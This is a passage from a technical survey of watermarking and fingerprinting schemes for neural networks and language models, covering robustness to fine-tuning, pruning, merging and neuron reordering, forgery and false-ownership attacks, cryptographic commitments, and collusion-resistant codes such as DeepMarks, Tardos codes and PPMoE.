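### Several marks in one model

Yao, Song and Jin (2025) explain in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* that overwriting damages the existing watermark because different messages often push the same weights in conflicting directions. Training for the new message can then move the old message's projections across their boundaries.

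A zero-bit mark in 512 secret weights remains detectable even if someone replaces half of those weights with unrelated values. The correlation with the original falls from 1 to about 0.5, which is still around 11 standard deviations above chance. If each weight had instead held one bit of a 512-bit message, about a quarter of the message would now be wrong, since half of the replaced bits would match by luck.

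In a test, the standards body MPAI inserted five watermarks of this correlation type into the same network, one after another. The correlation depended on how many weights the marks shared, so keeping their positions secret and separate protects both kinds of watermark.

Yao and colleagues reduce the number of weights that an owner and an attacker share by filtering the weights with the message itself. The owner hashes a secret key to produce the message, repeats it along the list of weights and keeps only the weights paired with a 1. The owner can then apply the same filter to the remaining weights. In an example with 16 weights, an owner with the message 1010 and an attacker with 0110 each keep eight after one round, of which they share four. After two rounds, they each keep four and share none. However, each round leaves about half as many weights to carry the message.

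*LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) presents a scheme for language models that several contributors fine-tune in turn. Each contributor adds a mark without knowing the others' keys.

1. The contributor measures which directions in a layer's activations matter to the model's task and how strongly simulated compression disturbs them. The mark may change only weights that score well on both measures.
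2. The key assigns weights to each bit and gives each weight a random sign. The bit's projection is the sum of the signed weights.
3. If the projection is on the correct side by at least 0.5, the contributor leaves it alone. Otherwise, the contributor divides the shortfall equally among the permitted weights.
4. Several weight matrices carry copies of each part of the message. The decoder adds their projections, so copies with large margins count for more.

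For example, if a bit should be 1 and its projection is −0.1, the shortfall is 0.6. With 300 permitted weights, each needs to change by only 0.002.

The researchers tested three language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, using medical, legal and mathematical texts. The original developer added a 32-bit mark, and three contributors then each fine-tuned the model and added their own. None of the four messages had errors at any stage. In separate tests, 12 marks coexisted in one model, and a 512-bit message also had no errors. The scheme can therefore carry more marks and longer messages, but the tests do not show how message length affects errors, because none occurred.

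Two earlier schemes did worse in the same sequence. With EmMark, the first medical mark matched only 14 of its 32 bits after one round of fine-tuning, which is no better than chance. With ELLMark, it still matched 27, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because by the end of the sequence wrong keys matched 77% of the bits on average and correct keys matched 80%. At a 75% threshold, the detector accepted 88% of 200 claims made with wrong keys. With LineageMark, it accepted one in 200 such claims, close to the 0.35% that the binomial formula predicts.

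### Fine-tuning, quantization and pruning

Fine-tuning does more damage as the training steps grow. Zhang and colleagues tested this by raising the learning rate, which sets the step size.

| Learning rate | Correct bits out of 32 | Passes the 75% presence test | Whole message correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−5 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| 10^−4 | 29 | Yes | No |
| 10^−3 | 26 | Yes | No |
| 10^−2 | 25 | Yes | No |

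The mark remained detectable at learning rates 100 times higher than the lowest one that damaged the message. However, the researchers do not report how well the model still worked at those rates, and such large steps could easily ruin it. The marks also survived five lighter fine-tuning methods without errors, but this is a much easier test because some of those methods only add material to the model's input and leave its weights unchanged.

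More training on the original task can damage a message more than training on a new one. Tondi and colleagues found that further training on traffic signs flipped 9.7% of the bits in one 1,024-bit message, while switching to CIFAR-10 flipped 0.09%. The damage apparently depends more on how far the marked weights move than on how different the tasks seem.

Rounding errors from quantization are unrelated to the key, so they tend to cancel in a projection over many weights. In LineageMark, eight-bit quantization caused no bit errors in any of the four marks. Four-bit quantization left at least 29 of the 32 bits correct in each mark, so all four passed the presence test even where some bits were wrong.

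Fixed weights were even more robust. Tondi and colleagues found no bit errors when weights were reduced to four bits, although simple rounding had already made the networks practically useless at eight. Simple rounding would therefore ruin the model before it removed the message.

Fixed weights also withstood pruning of the smallest weights, as the basic scheme had. In tests by Tondi and colleagues, bits flipped only after pruning had made the networks unusable. Random pruning is harsher because it also removes large weights. LineageMark had no errors with 40% of the weights removed at random. At 60%, one of its four marks had five wrong bits, another had one, and the other two had none.

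*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tested whether detectors could still recognise text from modified language models. Quantization to four bits did no more harm than quantization to eight, and most marks survived heavy pruning. The paper attributes this to good compression methods being designed to preserve the model's behaviour, which includes the mark. It still concludes that current marks for openly released models are not durable enough.

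### Merging with another model

When two models are merged by averaging their weights, each projection becomes a weighted average of its values in the two models. Suppose the marked model's projections are all 2 in the correct direction, and the unmarked model's projections have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In an equal merge, a bit flips only if the unmarked model's projection is more than 2 in the wrong direction, which happens 2.3% of the time.

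If the marked model contributes 20% of the weights, a bit flips when the unmarked projection exceeds 0.5 in the wrong direction, which happens 31% of the time. A 256-bit message would then be unreadable without heavy redundancy, but its presence would still be easy to detect.

*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* found that marks made by editing the weights directly survived merging better than those made by other methods.

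### Rearranged neurons

Anyone can reorder the neurons in a hidden layer, or the filters in the basic scheme, without changing the network's output. This does not affect a trigger-set mark, but a white-box decoder may read the message from the wrong positions.

Presence does not outlast the message when the entries of w are shuffled at random. Multiplying the shuffled entries by the old key gives projections that are almost unrelated to the original ones, so about half the bits are wrong and the decoder and detector both fail. The shuffle leaves the values of the weights unchanged, so putting them back in order restores both the message and the mark.

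Li, Wang and Zhu (2021), in *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment*, describe all white-box schemes as vulnerable to rearrangement. *SoK* tested rearrangement on three white-box schemes and found that it removed only the DeepSigns mark. The disagreement may depend on which layer was rearranged. In the basic scheme, averaging the filters protects the message when someone shuffles the marked layer, but shuffling the layer before it reorders the inputs and therefore the entries in w.

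Li, Wang and Zhu propose returning the neurons to their original order before reading the mark. Even 64 neurons have about 10^89 possible orders, too many for the owner to try, so each neuron has to be recognisable on its own. This is harder if someone has also fine-tuned the model. *Find the Lady* (2023) studies how to recognise reordered neurons when noise has also changed their weights.

Language models allow other rearrangements with the same effect. An attention layer, which determines how strongly the model relates one token to another, uses two matrices called W_Q and W_K. The model's output depends on their product W_Qᵀ W_K. Brown and colleagues describe how to transform both matrices with an invertible matrix O so that this product stays the same:

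(O^−ᵀ W_Q)ᵀ (O W_K) = W_Qᵀ O^−1 O W_K = W_Qᵀ W_K.

This would scramble a message stored in W_Q alone, but not one that the decoder reads from the product. Brown and colleagues' forensic mark is in a different kind of layer, but that layer's inputs can also be reordered without affecting the model. Unless the verifier restores the original order, the decoder would read the wrong weights, however good its error-correcting code is.

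### Comparing different schemes

Comparisons across schemes may help show whether zero-bit marks are more robust than multi-bit ones. *SoK*, the largest early comparison, tested 11 zero-bit and multi-bit schemes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An attack succeeded if it removed the mark and lowered the model's accuracy by no more than five percentage points. No scheme survived every attack, and training a copy of the model on its answers was generally the most effective attack.

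The entangled watermark, a zero-bit scheme, was the hardest to remove on ImageNet, where a successful attack lowered accuracy by three percentage points. Attacks on the other schemes lowered it by at most two. But the weaker schemes included trigger sets as well as messages, and every mark had 100 bits or triggers. The study therefore compares complete designs and cannot isolate the effect of a payload.

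The comparison also counts a watermark as surviving if its presence can still be detected. On CIFAR-10, the basic scheme passed if 58 of its 100 bits matched. By the capacity bound, a 100-bit message with 42% of its bits wrong can carry only about two bits of payload. A scheme could therefore count as robust after losing almost all of its ability to identify customers.

The required match rate also varied widely between schemes. BlackMarks needed 62% on CIFAR-10 and 81% on ImageNet because unmarked networks already returned many of its bits correctly.

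More recently, MPAI tested a message in the weights and a trigger set against the same modifications. The table shows the results for ResNet8, a small image classifier, with the relative increase in its classification error in brackets.

| Modification | Bits wrong in the message | Trigger labels kept |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more epochs of training | 0% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
| Moderate random noise | 0% (19%) | 77% (13%) |
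| Four-bit quantization | 0% (13%) | 54% (39%) |
| Pruning half the weights | 0% (73%) | 30% (161%) |

Here the multi-bit message survived intact, while the zero-bit mark lost most of its labels. The message was embedded with the basic scheme, which reads each bit from a combination of many weights. A trigger label depends on the whole network's output for an unusual input, and a change to any layer can change that output. Where a scheme stores its mark can therefore matter more than whether the mark has a payload.

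The trigger set could still prove presence after pruning. MPAI requires more than 40% of the labels to match, so it would reject the pruned network. But with 100 triggers and labels drawn at random from ten classes, requiring only 30 matches would keep the false-alarm probability below 10^−7.

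## What a payload adds to a claim of ownership

A decoder's output depends on the key as well as the network's weights, so someone who can choose the key after seeing the weights can make the decoder output any name. Decoding the words "Property of Alice" from a disputed network is therefore not necessarily much better proof of ownership than a detector's plain yes.

### Finding any message in any weights

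In the basic scheme, negating a row X_j of the key flips the sign of its projection, because (−X_j)·w = −(X_j·w), and so flips the bit. In the two-bit example, the decoder read the projections 0.5 and −0.45 as 1 and 0. If a forger replaces the second row, (−1, 0.5, −0.5), with (1, −0.5, 0.5), the second projection becomes 0.45 and the message becomes 1 and 1, without any change to the weights.

A forger can make a network appear to carry a chosen message of any length, even if nobody has marked the network. The forger draws a random matrix, reads the bits it gives and flips the signs of the rows that give wrong bits, about half of them. ST-DM has the same weakness, because sin(−x) = −sin(x). So does DeepSigns, which applies the same kind of projection to activations.

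The sizes of the projections could reveal a forgery, because training pushes the projections of a genuine mark away from zero, while many of the forged ones lie close to it. Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, forged a 256-bit mark by optimising the key instead. This took 50 seconds, or 2.5% of the time needed to train the network, and used no training data. The entries of the forged key looked much like those of the real one. The projections still had a different distribution, but a decoder that keeps only their signs discards this difference. The decoder still read every forged bit correctly after the network was fine-tuned on two other image collections.

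Zero-bit marks have the same problem, since a forger can query a network first and present its outputs as secret labels chosen in advance. Fan and colleagues also forged triggers that looked like the owner's and assigned them random labels. The network gave every real and forged trigger its assigned label. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, it did so for 25.0% of the real triggers and 27.8% of the forged ones.

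A forger can also remove the owner's mark first. *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tested removal followed by forgery, which leaves a network that responds to the forger's triggers but no longer to the owner's.

Researchers call these forgeries ambiguity attacks, a term that *FedSOV* (2023) traces to image watermarking. Fan and colleagues argue that such attacks are always possible if the network's ordinary performance does not depend on the mark. Their proof also assumes that the forger can choose any key that satisfies the detector. A scheme can therefore resist forgery by limiting which keys a judge accepts or by making the network's accuracy depend on the key.

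### Committing to the key before release

Adi and colleagues limit the keys with a cryptographic commitment, which lets someone fix a secret that they cannot change later and that nobody else can see until they reveal it. One way to make a commitment is to publish a hash of the secret combined with a random string.

1. The owner generates the triggers and their labels, and publishes a commitment to each one.
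2. The owner trains the network on the triggers and releases it.
3. In a dispute, the owner gives the judge the triggers, labels and random strings.
4. The judge checks that they match the commitments, that every label is wrong for its image, and that the suspect network gives nearly all of these labels.

Requiring wrong labels stops a claimant from committing to photographs of trucks labelled "truck", which any good classifier would recognise. The commitments also need a reliable date, so Adi and colleagues suggest a time-stamped public record such as a blockchain. An owner can commit to a projection matrix and a message in the same way. A forger who needs the finished weights to make a key cannot commit to it until the network is released.

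Opening the commitments reveals the triggers, and a dishonest judge could use them to remove the mark. For public verification, Adi and colleagues propose that the verifier open a random half of the commitments and check only those labels. If the owner had cheated on k triggers, all k would stay hidden with probability 2^−k, or about one in a million when k is 20. The owner then shows that the network gives the labels that are still sealed, using a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that a statement is true. Adi and colleagues left a practical version of this proof to future work.

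### An early date can support a false claim

Commitments stop a forger who starts with someone else's finished network, but a dishonest claimant can prepare a false claim before that network exists. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, showed that specially altered images can make many independently trained networks give the same wrong answers. The claimant can register such images as triggers, wait for a competitor to release a network, and accuse the competitor of theft.

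The researchers tested false claims against six schemes, with thresholds set halfway between the results for independent networks and those for stolen copies. The claims succeeded against all six. For Adi and colleagues' scheme on CIFAR-10, the threshold was 29% of the labels, and a network with a different design and training data matched 94.3%. Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, which the researchers could only query, matched 68.4% against a threshold of 42.4%.

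Assigning labels at random does not prevent a false claim of ownership if the claimant can still alter the images to fit them. When researchers altered images to produce particular wrong labels, the CIFAR-10 network gave the intended label for 69.3% of them. The binomial bound on the probability of matching random labels by chance therefore holds only if the claimant fixes the images before drawing the labels.

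A message does not protect a black-box scheme either. Liu and colleagues include BlackMarks among the schemes that fit their general attack, although they did not test the attack on it. They exclude schemes that read the weights. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports the same weakness in methods that identify a model from its natural behaviour without adding a mark. With these methods, a dishonest developer who registers early can claim models that others register later.

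A judge can guard against such claims by training several independent networks and rejecting any triggers that also work on them. The judge would have to limit the number of claims, or a claimant could use repeated attempts to learn how those networks respond. The judge could instead generate the triggers, but the owner would then have to contact the judge before every release, even if no dispute follows.

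### Deriving the mark from an identity

A one-way hash can take away most of a claimant's freedom to fit the key to the message. Yao and colleagues' scheme hashes the secret key to produce the message, and the owner can add identifying text to the hash. The judge recomputes the hash and rejects any message that does not match. A forger can no longer correct one bit by reversing a row of the key, because any change to the key changes about half the bits of the expected message. *SSL-WM* (2022) does the same for triggers by hashing the owner's details and a secret key into the trigger pattern. Forgers can hash their own names, but the network won't respond to the resulting patterns.

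The drawback is that the message is now a string of random-looking bits. The judge knows it in advance and only checks that it matches, so the scheme is zero-bit in practice. An owner who wants a readable name could instead include it in the hash that generates the projection matrix, so that changing the name would also change the matrix.

A forger can still try many keys, or many spellings of a name, until one works. Each attempt succeeds with the false-alarm probability p from the binomial test, so the forger needs 1/p attempts on average.

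| Message length | Attempts if every bit must match | Attempts if 10% may be wrong | Attempts if 25% may be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.3 × 10^9 | 780,000 | 290 |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 2.2 × 10^11 | 26,000 |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 1.6 × 10^8 |
| 256 bits | 1.2 × 10^77 | 3.4 × 10^42 | 4.1 × 10^15 |

A forger with a copy of the weights can make these attempts privately. At a million attempts per second, forging a 128-bit mark with 25% errors would take under three minutes, and a 256-bit mark about 130 years. An owner who wants a mark to stay valid after heavy damage therefore needs a long one.

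Protection against forgery depends on how many bits the judge compares, which can be far more or fewer than the payload contains. A zero-bit mark with 256 secret bits is as hard to forge as a 256-bit message. But if those 256 bits encode a 14-bit customer number, the judge may check only the number after error correction. In that case, if the decoder always outputs some number, a forger needs only about 16,000 attempts to get the right one.

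Registration can prevent the search. Li, Zhao and colleagues suggest that a copyright authority could issue the owner's identity information. If the authority gave each owner a single identity and added its own random string to the hash before the network's release, a forger would have only one attempt.

### ChainMarks

ChainMarks uses hashing to protect a trigger set. Choi and colleagues assume that the attacker has a copy of the network's weights or a close surrogate, but does not know the triggers, and that a trusted third party judges the claim. The triggers are the hash chain described earlier, and their labels come from the owner's digital signature. With a secret seed K, a one-way function F and L inputs, the chain is

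B_L = F(K), and B_(i−1) = F(B_i) for i from L down to 2.

The judge regenerates the inputs from K. A forger can adjust an image until the network gives the right label, but the image must also be the hash of the next one in the chain. Gradient-based optimisation can't meet this second condition because a hash function has no gradient to follow.

The owner can also reveal the chain a little at a time, starting with B_1, and keep the remaining inputs for later disputes. Knowing the first 20 inputs does not help anyone calculate the 21st, because that would require reversing F.

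Embedding the mark lowered accuracy from 92.3% to 91.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.1% to 68.3% on CIFAR-100. Forging triggers by optimisation worked against the four other schemes in the comparison but failed against ChainMarks. Li, Zhao and colleagues credit the idea of chaining pseudorandom triggers to a 2020 study.

The weak point is the low threshold of 14 matches out of 100. Choi and colleagues put the chance of guessing that many at about 2 × 10^−12, but they also report that a CIFAR-10 network gave the same label to 99.6% of ten million random inputs. Almost any chain will therefore match wherever that label appears in the signature. If it appears ten times, trying new seeds will rarely produce more than about ten matches, which explains the tiny probability.

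But a forger who can also vary the signature only needs one that contains the common label at least 14 times, which would take about eight attempts on average. Varying it may be easy, since Choi and colleagues give a hash of the owner's name as an example signature. With the binomial threshold of 29 matches, the forger would need more than ten million attempts. In Choi and colleagues' example of a partial disclosure, which requires 14 matches among the first 20 inputs, a random signature would pass about once in five billion attempts.

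### Passports

Fan and colleagues chose to make the network's accuracy depend on the key. Many networks multiply each filter's output by a scale factor γ and then add a shift β, both of which they learn in training. In their scheme, the network calculates these numbers from the layer's weights W and a secret "passport" P:

γ = Avg(W ∗ P_γ) and β = Avg(W ∗ P_β),

where ∗ is the layer's filtering operation. A wrong passport gives wrong scale factors, which disrupt the network's calculations.

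The signs of the scale factors can also carry a message, one bit per filter. A network whose message was "this is an example signature" classified 90.89% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 91.12% for an ordinary network. With a completely wrong signature, accuracy fell to 11.44%. Forgers trying to work out a new passport with the original training data reached at most 84% accuracy with this type of network and 70% with another.

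The owner can give the passport to users, which makes the network about 10% slower to run. The owner can instead keep it secret and train the network to work both with and without it, but this more than doubles the training time.

In *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023) forged passports using less than 10% of the training data, and the networks came within two percentage points of their original accuracy. Fan and colleagues had concluded that forging a passport without losing accuracy was impossible. Chen and colleagues also showed why substitute passports exist. After they retrained a network from different starting signs, it was still close to its original accuracy of 94.7%, although only about 60% of the signs matched the originals. The spare freedom that lets a network carry a watermark also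 lets it work with more than one passport. An early commitment would still help, because a forger cannot date a substitute passport to before the network's release.

### Two valid marks in one network

A thief can also embed a second mark that the network really learns, using a random key and a correct hash. Both marks may then pass, as in the overwriting test by Poursiami and colleagues.

Suppose Alice commits to a key in March and releases a network marked with her name in April. Bob takes a copy, embeds the message "Property of Bob" and commits to a key in May. The judge can read both names perfectly, but neither message shows who came first. A date in the message would not help, since Bob could falsely write "January". The judge needs the dates of the commitments, which come from outside the network. Liu and colleagues' procedure favours the earlier commitment. If Alice had waited until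 after the release to commit to her key, Bob could have committed to his first.

The marks sometimes contain evidence of which was added first. Adi and colleagues trained a network with one trigger set, added a second set afterwards, and then fine-tuned the network. The original labels survived, but many of the new ones disappeared. However, the first mark had been present throughout training, so an owner who adds a mark to a finished network can't rely on this difference.

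The judge could also test each party's committed network for the other party's mark. Bob's network contains Alice's mark because he started from her network, but Alice's network should not contain Bob's mark. This test requires the parties to commit to their networks as well as their keys, as they do in Liu and colleagues' procedure.

A model can carry two marks without anyone cheating. When several contributors fine-tune a model in turn, as in LineageMark, each can have a legitimate mark. The names then show who took part, and the registration dates show in what order.

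### What the name itself contributes

Putting the owner's name in the payload is of limited use to strangers, because reading it requires the owner's secret key. Someone who finds a leaked model but lacks the key cannot use the payload to identify the owner, and a judge who receives the key already knows who is making the claim. If the industry agreed on one public key for all models, anyone could use it to overwrite the messages. The owner learns something new from the payload mainly when it could hold any of many names, such as that of the customer who received a particular copy.

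A digital signature in the message adds protection against false attribution. Bob could write Alice's name into a harmful model to shift the blame, but he could not sign a new statement as Alice. The signed statement has to refer to one specific model, for example by including the commitment to its key. Otherwise, Bob could copy a signature that Alice had revealed in an earlier dispute. Even a valid signature shows only that Alice approved the statement, not that she trained the network.

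Alice can sign the commitment and publish both in a dated register instead of embedding the signature in the network, where its 1,024 or so bits, plus hundreds more for redundancy, would use up capacity. The register then supplies the name and the date, and a zero-bit mark is enough to connect them to the weights.

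## Tracing leaked copies when recipients collude

To trace a leak, a company needs each recipient's copy to carry a different message, because a test of ownership can't distinguish between copies that would all pass it. Telling n recipients apart takes at least log₂ n bits, so 10,000 recipients require at least 14 bits.

That minimum is enough if each leak comes from a single recipient, but not if several recipients collude by combining their copies. Averaging the weights of two copies takes no training data and hardly any computation. The averaged model usually works about as well as the originals, because the copies differ in little except their marks.

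For example, a company might number 16 customers in binary and embed each number with the basic scheme of Uchida and colleagues. Customers 5 (0101) and 6 (0110) then average their copies. Their first two bits agree, so the projections for those bits keep their signs. For each of the last two bits, one customer's projection is positive and the other's is negative, so the average is close to zero and could have either sign. The decoder therefore outputs 4, 5, 6 or 7 with roughly equal probability, and about half the time the result is an innocent customer's number (4 or 7).

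To prevent this, the owner needs longer codewords, chosen so that a mixture of several still points to the recipients who made it.

### DeepMarks: codewords from a block design

Chen, Darvish Rohani and Koushanfar (2018), in *DeepMarks*, took such a code from media watermarking and embedded it in neural networks. The code is based on a block design, which selects groups of k positions, called blocks, from a total of v. Every pair of positions appears together in exactly one block. Each recipient gets one block, so the number of recipients is

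n = v(v − 1) / (k(k − 1)).

With v = 7 and k = 3, this gives 42/6 = 7 recipients. Each recipient's codeword has a 0 at the positions in that recipient's block and a 1 everywhere else.

| Recipient | Block (positions with a 0) | Codeword |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 4 | 0010111 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 6 | 0101101 |
| 3 | 1, 5, 7 | 0111010 |
| 4 | 2, 3, 5 | 1001011 |
| 5 | 2, 6, 7 | 1011100 |
| 6 | 3, 4, 7 | 1100110 |
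| 7 | 4, 5, 6 | 1110001 |

Like the basic scheme, DeepMarks uses a secret random matrix to embed the codeword in averaged filter weights. But it trains each projection towards a fixed value, +1 for a 1 and −1 for a 0, rather than pushing it ever further from zero. The owner therefore knows what values to expect when several copies are averaged.

If recipients 6 and 7 average their copies, the seven readings become 1, 1, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0. The decoder outputs a 1 only for readings above 0.85, so it produces 1100000, the logical AND of the two codewords.

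The owner then looks for recipients whose blocks lie entirely within positions 3 to 7, where this result has zeros. Only the blocks {3, 4, 7} and {4, 5, 6} do, and they belong to recipients 6 and 7. The method works for every pair of recipients. Any two blocks share exactly one position, so together they cover five positions and leave two 1s. Each of the 21 pairs of recipients leaves a different one of the 21 possible pairs of 1s.

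Three colluders leave either one 1 or none, and other groups could leave the same bits. For example, recipients 1, 2 and 3 leave 0000000, but so do six other groups of three and many larger groups. In general, the code identifies coalitions of up to k − 1 recipients.

The survey by Li and colleagues describes the code with 0 and 1 swapped, so that each codeword has only three 1s. That version would not work with an AND, because any two recipients would share a single 1, and three different pairs would share the same 1.

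The decoder's threshold also discards useful information by reducing the averages to an AND. When recipients 1, 2 and 3 average their copies, the reading is −1 at position 1 and 1/3 at all the others, and no other coalition produces these values. With exact readings and copies weighted equally, the averages in this small code would identify a coalition of any size.

Chen and colleagues tested a code with 31 positions and blocks of six, which supports 31 recipients. In 10,000 random simulations for each coalition size, the owner identified every member of coalitions of up to five and accused nobody else. The results were the same for a small MNIST network and a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, and marking did not lower the accuracy of either. As coalitions grew further, the share of colluders identified eventually fell to 19.35%, or six in 31, the same as accusing six recipients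 at random.

A block design for 10,000 recipients and coalitions of five would need roughly 550 positions, whereas 14 bits are enough to give each recipient a distinct identifier. The simpler method of giving each recipient a separate direction in the weights would need 10,000 directions. One misread bit in the block design's code can make the AND match a different coalition or none.

### Tardos codes: random symbols with secret biases

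In *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, Tardos (2003) accepted a small probability of error in return for shorter codewords. For n recipients, c colluders and an error probability of ε, the length grows in proportion to c² log(n/ε). An earlier code by Boneh and Shaw was about the square of that length. Tardos also proved that no code can be shorter by more than a constant factor.

The proof relies on the marking assumption, under which the leaked copy must keep any symbol that all the colluders share, but the colluders can choose which of their symbols to use where they differ.

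Laarhoven and de Weger (2011), in *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes*, describe a version that treats 0s and 1s alike.

1. For each position, the owner draws a secret bias p, the probability that a recipient gets a 1 there. The distribution favours values close to 0 or 1.
2. The owner draws each recipient's symbols independently, using these biases.
3. The owner reads the leaked copy and gives every recipient a score at each position. If the leaked symbol had probability r, recipients with the same symbol gain √((1 − r)/r), and the others lose √(r/(1 − r)).
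4. The owner adds up each recipient's scores and accuses everyone whose total exceeds a threshold.

Sharing a rare symbol with the leaked copy is therefore strong evidence. If p = 0.1 and the leaked copy has a 1, recipients with a 1 gain 3 points and those with a 0 lose a third of a point. An innocent recipient's expected score is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1/3 = 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Over ℓ positions, their total score has an expected value of zero and a standard deviation of √ℓ, whatever the colluders do.

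The biases have to vary because three colluders could avoid detection if every bias were p = 1/2. Each match would then score +1 and each mismatch −1. All three colluders would agree at a quarter of the positions, where they would gain three points in total. At the rest, they could use the symbol that only one of them has, for a total of 1 − 2 = −1. Their expected total per position would be 3/4 − 3/4 = 0, the same as for innocent recipients. With biases close to 0 or 1, colluders agree more often, and they can't change the symbols on which they agree.

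With the recommended distribution of biases, the colluders together gain about 2/π ≈ 0.64 points per position. After ℓ positions, the c colluders have an average of about 0.64ℓ/c points each. This average has to stand out from random variation of size √ℓ, so ℓ has to grow with c².

Later work mostly reduced the constant in front of c². The table applies the results to five colluders among 10,000 recipients, with at most a 0.1% chance of accusing anyone innocent. The last two rows come from *Capacities and Capacity-Achieving Decoders for Various Fingerprinting Games* (Laarhoven, 2014). They are limits for very large numbers of recipients and do not include a specific error probability.

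| Result | Length | Positions for this example |
|---|---|---|
| Tardos's original construction | 100c² ln(n/ε) | 40,300 |
| Laarhoven and de Weger, any coalition size | 23.79c² ln(n/ε) | 9,600 |
| Laarhoven and de Weger, limit for large coalitions | 4.93c² ln(n/ε) | 2,000 |
| Best possible, two symbols | 2c² ln n | 460 |
| Best possible, q = 4 symbols | 2c² ln(n)/(q − 1) | 150 |

Even 9,600 bits is more than the 7,168 that Li, Tondi and Barni embedded across three layers of a network. The code must be this long because its guarantee covers any strategy that respects the marking assumption. If the owner knew that the colluders would use the most common symbol at each position, about 145 positions would be enough by Laarhoven's formula. When the owner does not know the strategy, large coalitions are hardest to trace if they copy each symbol from a randomly chosen member.

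Averaged weights can be easier to trace than the theory assumes. In the theory, the owner sees only one symbol per position, but an average may also show how many colluders had each symbol.

### PPMoE: one adapter for each position and symbol

Many recent language models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain dozens of subnetworks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) describes PPMoE, a scheme that stores a codeword in these choices. PPMoE trains the parts of the mark once and then assembles each recipient's copy without further training.

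1. The owner chooses a codeword length k and a number of symbols q. The default is 16 positions with four symbols each.
2. Each position gets a secret trigger, such as an invented word placed before the prompt, and a layer near the middle of the model. Each of its four symbols gets its own expert in that layer. The owner avoids the experts that ordinary text uses most.
3. For each combination of position and symbol, the owner trains an adapter, a small set of changes to the model's attention weights. When the right trigger is present, the adapter makes the router choose the expert for that symbol at the last token of the prompt. Otherwise it should have no effect.
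4. To issue a copy, the owner draws a codeword from a Tardos-style codebook and adds the 16 matching adapters to the weights.

The routers and experts do not change. With 16 × 4 = 64 adapters, the owner can build 4^16 (about 4.3 billion) different copies. For OLMoE, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, training all the adapters took 1.3 hours on one graphics processor, and assembling a copy took 0.6 seconds on a desktop computer.

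Adapters that work separately can interfere with one another in the same model, so in every second training step the owner switches on 16 randomly chosen adapters and trains them to work together. With these steps, the decoder recovered the complete codeword from all 50 copies of OLMoE, compared with only 25 without them.

The 4.3 billion possible copies correspond to 32 bits, but the codebook carries less information because its random biases make some symbols more common than others. Two recipients therefore have the same symbol at a given position half the time, instead of a quarter of the time. On average, a position carries about 1.3 bits instead of two, so the whole codeword carries roughly 20 bits, which is still more than the 14 needed to number 10,000 recipients.

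### Reading a PPMoE codeword

An owner with white-box access can read the codeword in two ways. The first is to submit prompts containing each trigger and check which of the reserved experts the router selects more often than in the unmarked model. The second is to subtract the unmarked model's weights from the suspect's and work out which adapters add up to the difference. The coefficient is close to 1 for each adapter that is present and close to 0 for the rest.

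The tests covered five models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 4, with 50 marked copies of each. Both methods read every position correctly and, with up to 10,000 recipients, identified every unmodified copy.

If the suspect model runs behind an online service, the owner can use the adapters to build candidate copies and compare how well they predict the suspect's answers. Because testing all 4.3 billion candidates would be impractical, the owner first guesses each symbol separately, then tries changing one position at a time until no change improves the prediction.

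| Access | Queries per copy | Complete codewords recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the answers only | 128 | 234 of 240 |
| Full probabilities for the first token | 256 | 239 of 240 |

In the text-only tests, at least 98.8% of the positions were correct for every model and data set. A separate check tests whether the best candidate predicts the answers better than the unmarked model does. None of the five unmarked models passed, but the check uses these same models for comparison. Models from other developers would better test for false accusations.

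The marked copies kept an average of 96.9% of the original models' accuracy on four tasks. Liu and colleagues call the loss negligible, but some scores fell substantially. DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from 45.7% to 38.3% on a reading test, and Moonlight fell from 55.8% to 49.9% on a programming test.

### Identifying a copy from part of its codeword

Someone who suspects that the mark uses rarely chosen experts could remove them. In one test, the researchers removed the least used 25% of experts from every marked layer. Reading the router's choices then recovered only 69% to 77% of the positions, but the owner still traced at least 90% of the copies to the correct recipient out of 10,000.

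The remaining positions are often enough. By the estimate above, 12 of the 16 carry about 15 bits on average, slightly more than the minimum of 14. A missing reading can also help. If none of a position's reserved experts responds, the symbol probably belongs to a missing expert, which rules out recipients whose symbols belong to the experts that remain.

This margin disappears with heavier pruning. After half the experts were removed, the router's choices revealed 33% to 59% of the positions, and the owner identified between 12% and 73% of the copies, depending on the model. The owner still identified every copy by reading the weights, because the adapters are in the attention layers, which removing experts does not change.

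### Collusion against PPMoE

When several recipients average their copies, the coefficients read from the weights become fractions. If five colluders produce coefficients of 0.6 and 0.4 for two symbols at one position, three of them had the first symbol and two had the second. The owner then looks for a group of recipients whose codewords match these counts at every position, and accuses nobody if the evidence is ambiguous.

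The researchers averaged between two and 100 copies. The table shows the largest coalition they tested in which the owner identified every colluder in every trial, and then the largest in which the owner always identified at least one. The results were the same for all five models.

| Symbols × positions | 4 × 8 | 4 × 16 (default) | 4 × 32 | 16 × 8 | 16 × 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters | 32 | 64 | 128 | 128 | 192 |
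| 100 recipients | 5 / 8 | 20 / 30 | 64 / 100 | 64 / 100 | 64 / 100 |
| 1,000 recipients | 2 / 3 | 8 / 8 | 16 / 20 | 20 / 20 | 50 / 64 |
| 10,000 recipients | 0 / 0 | 5 / 5 | 8 / 8 | 8 / 8 | 20 / 20 |

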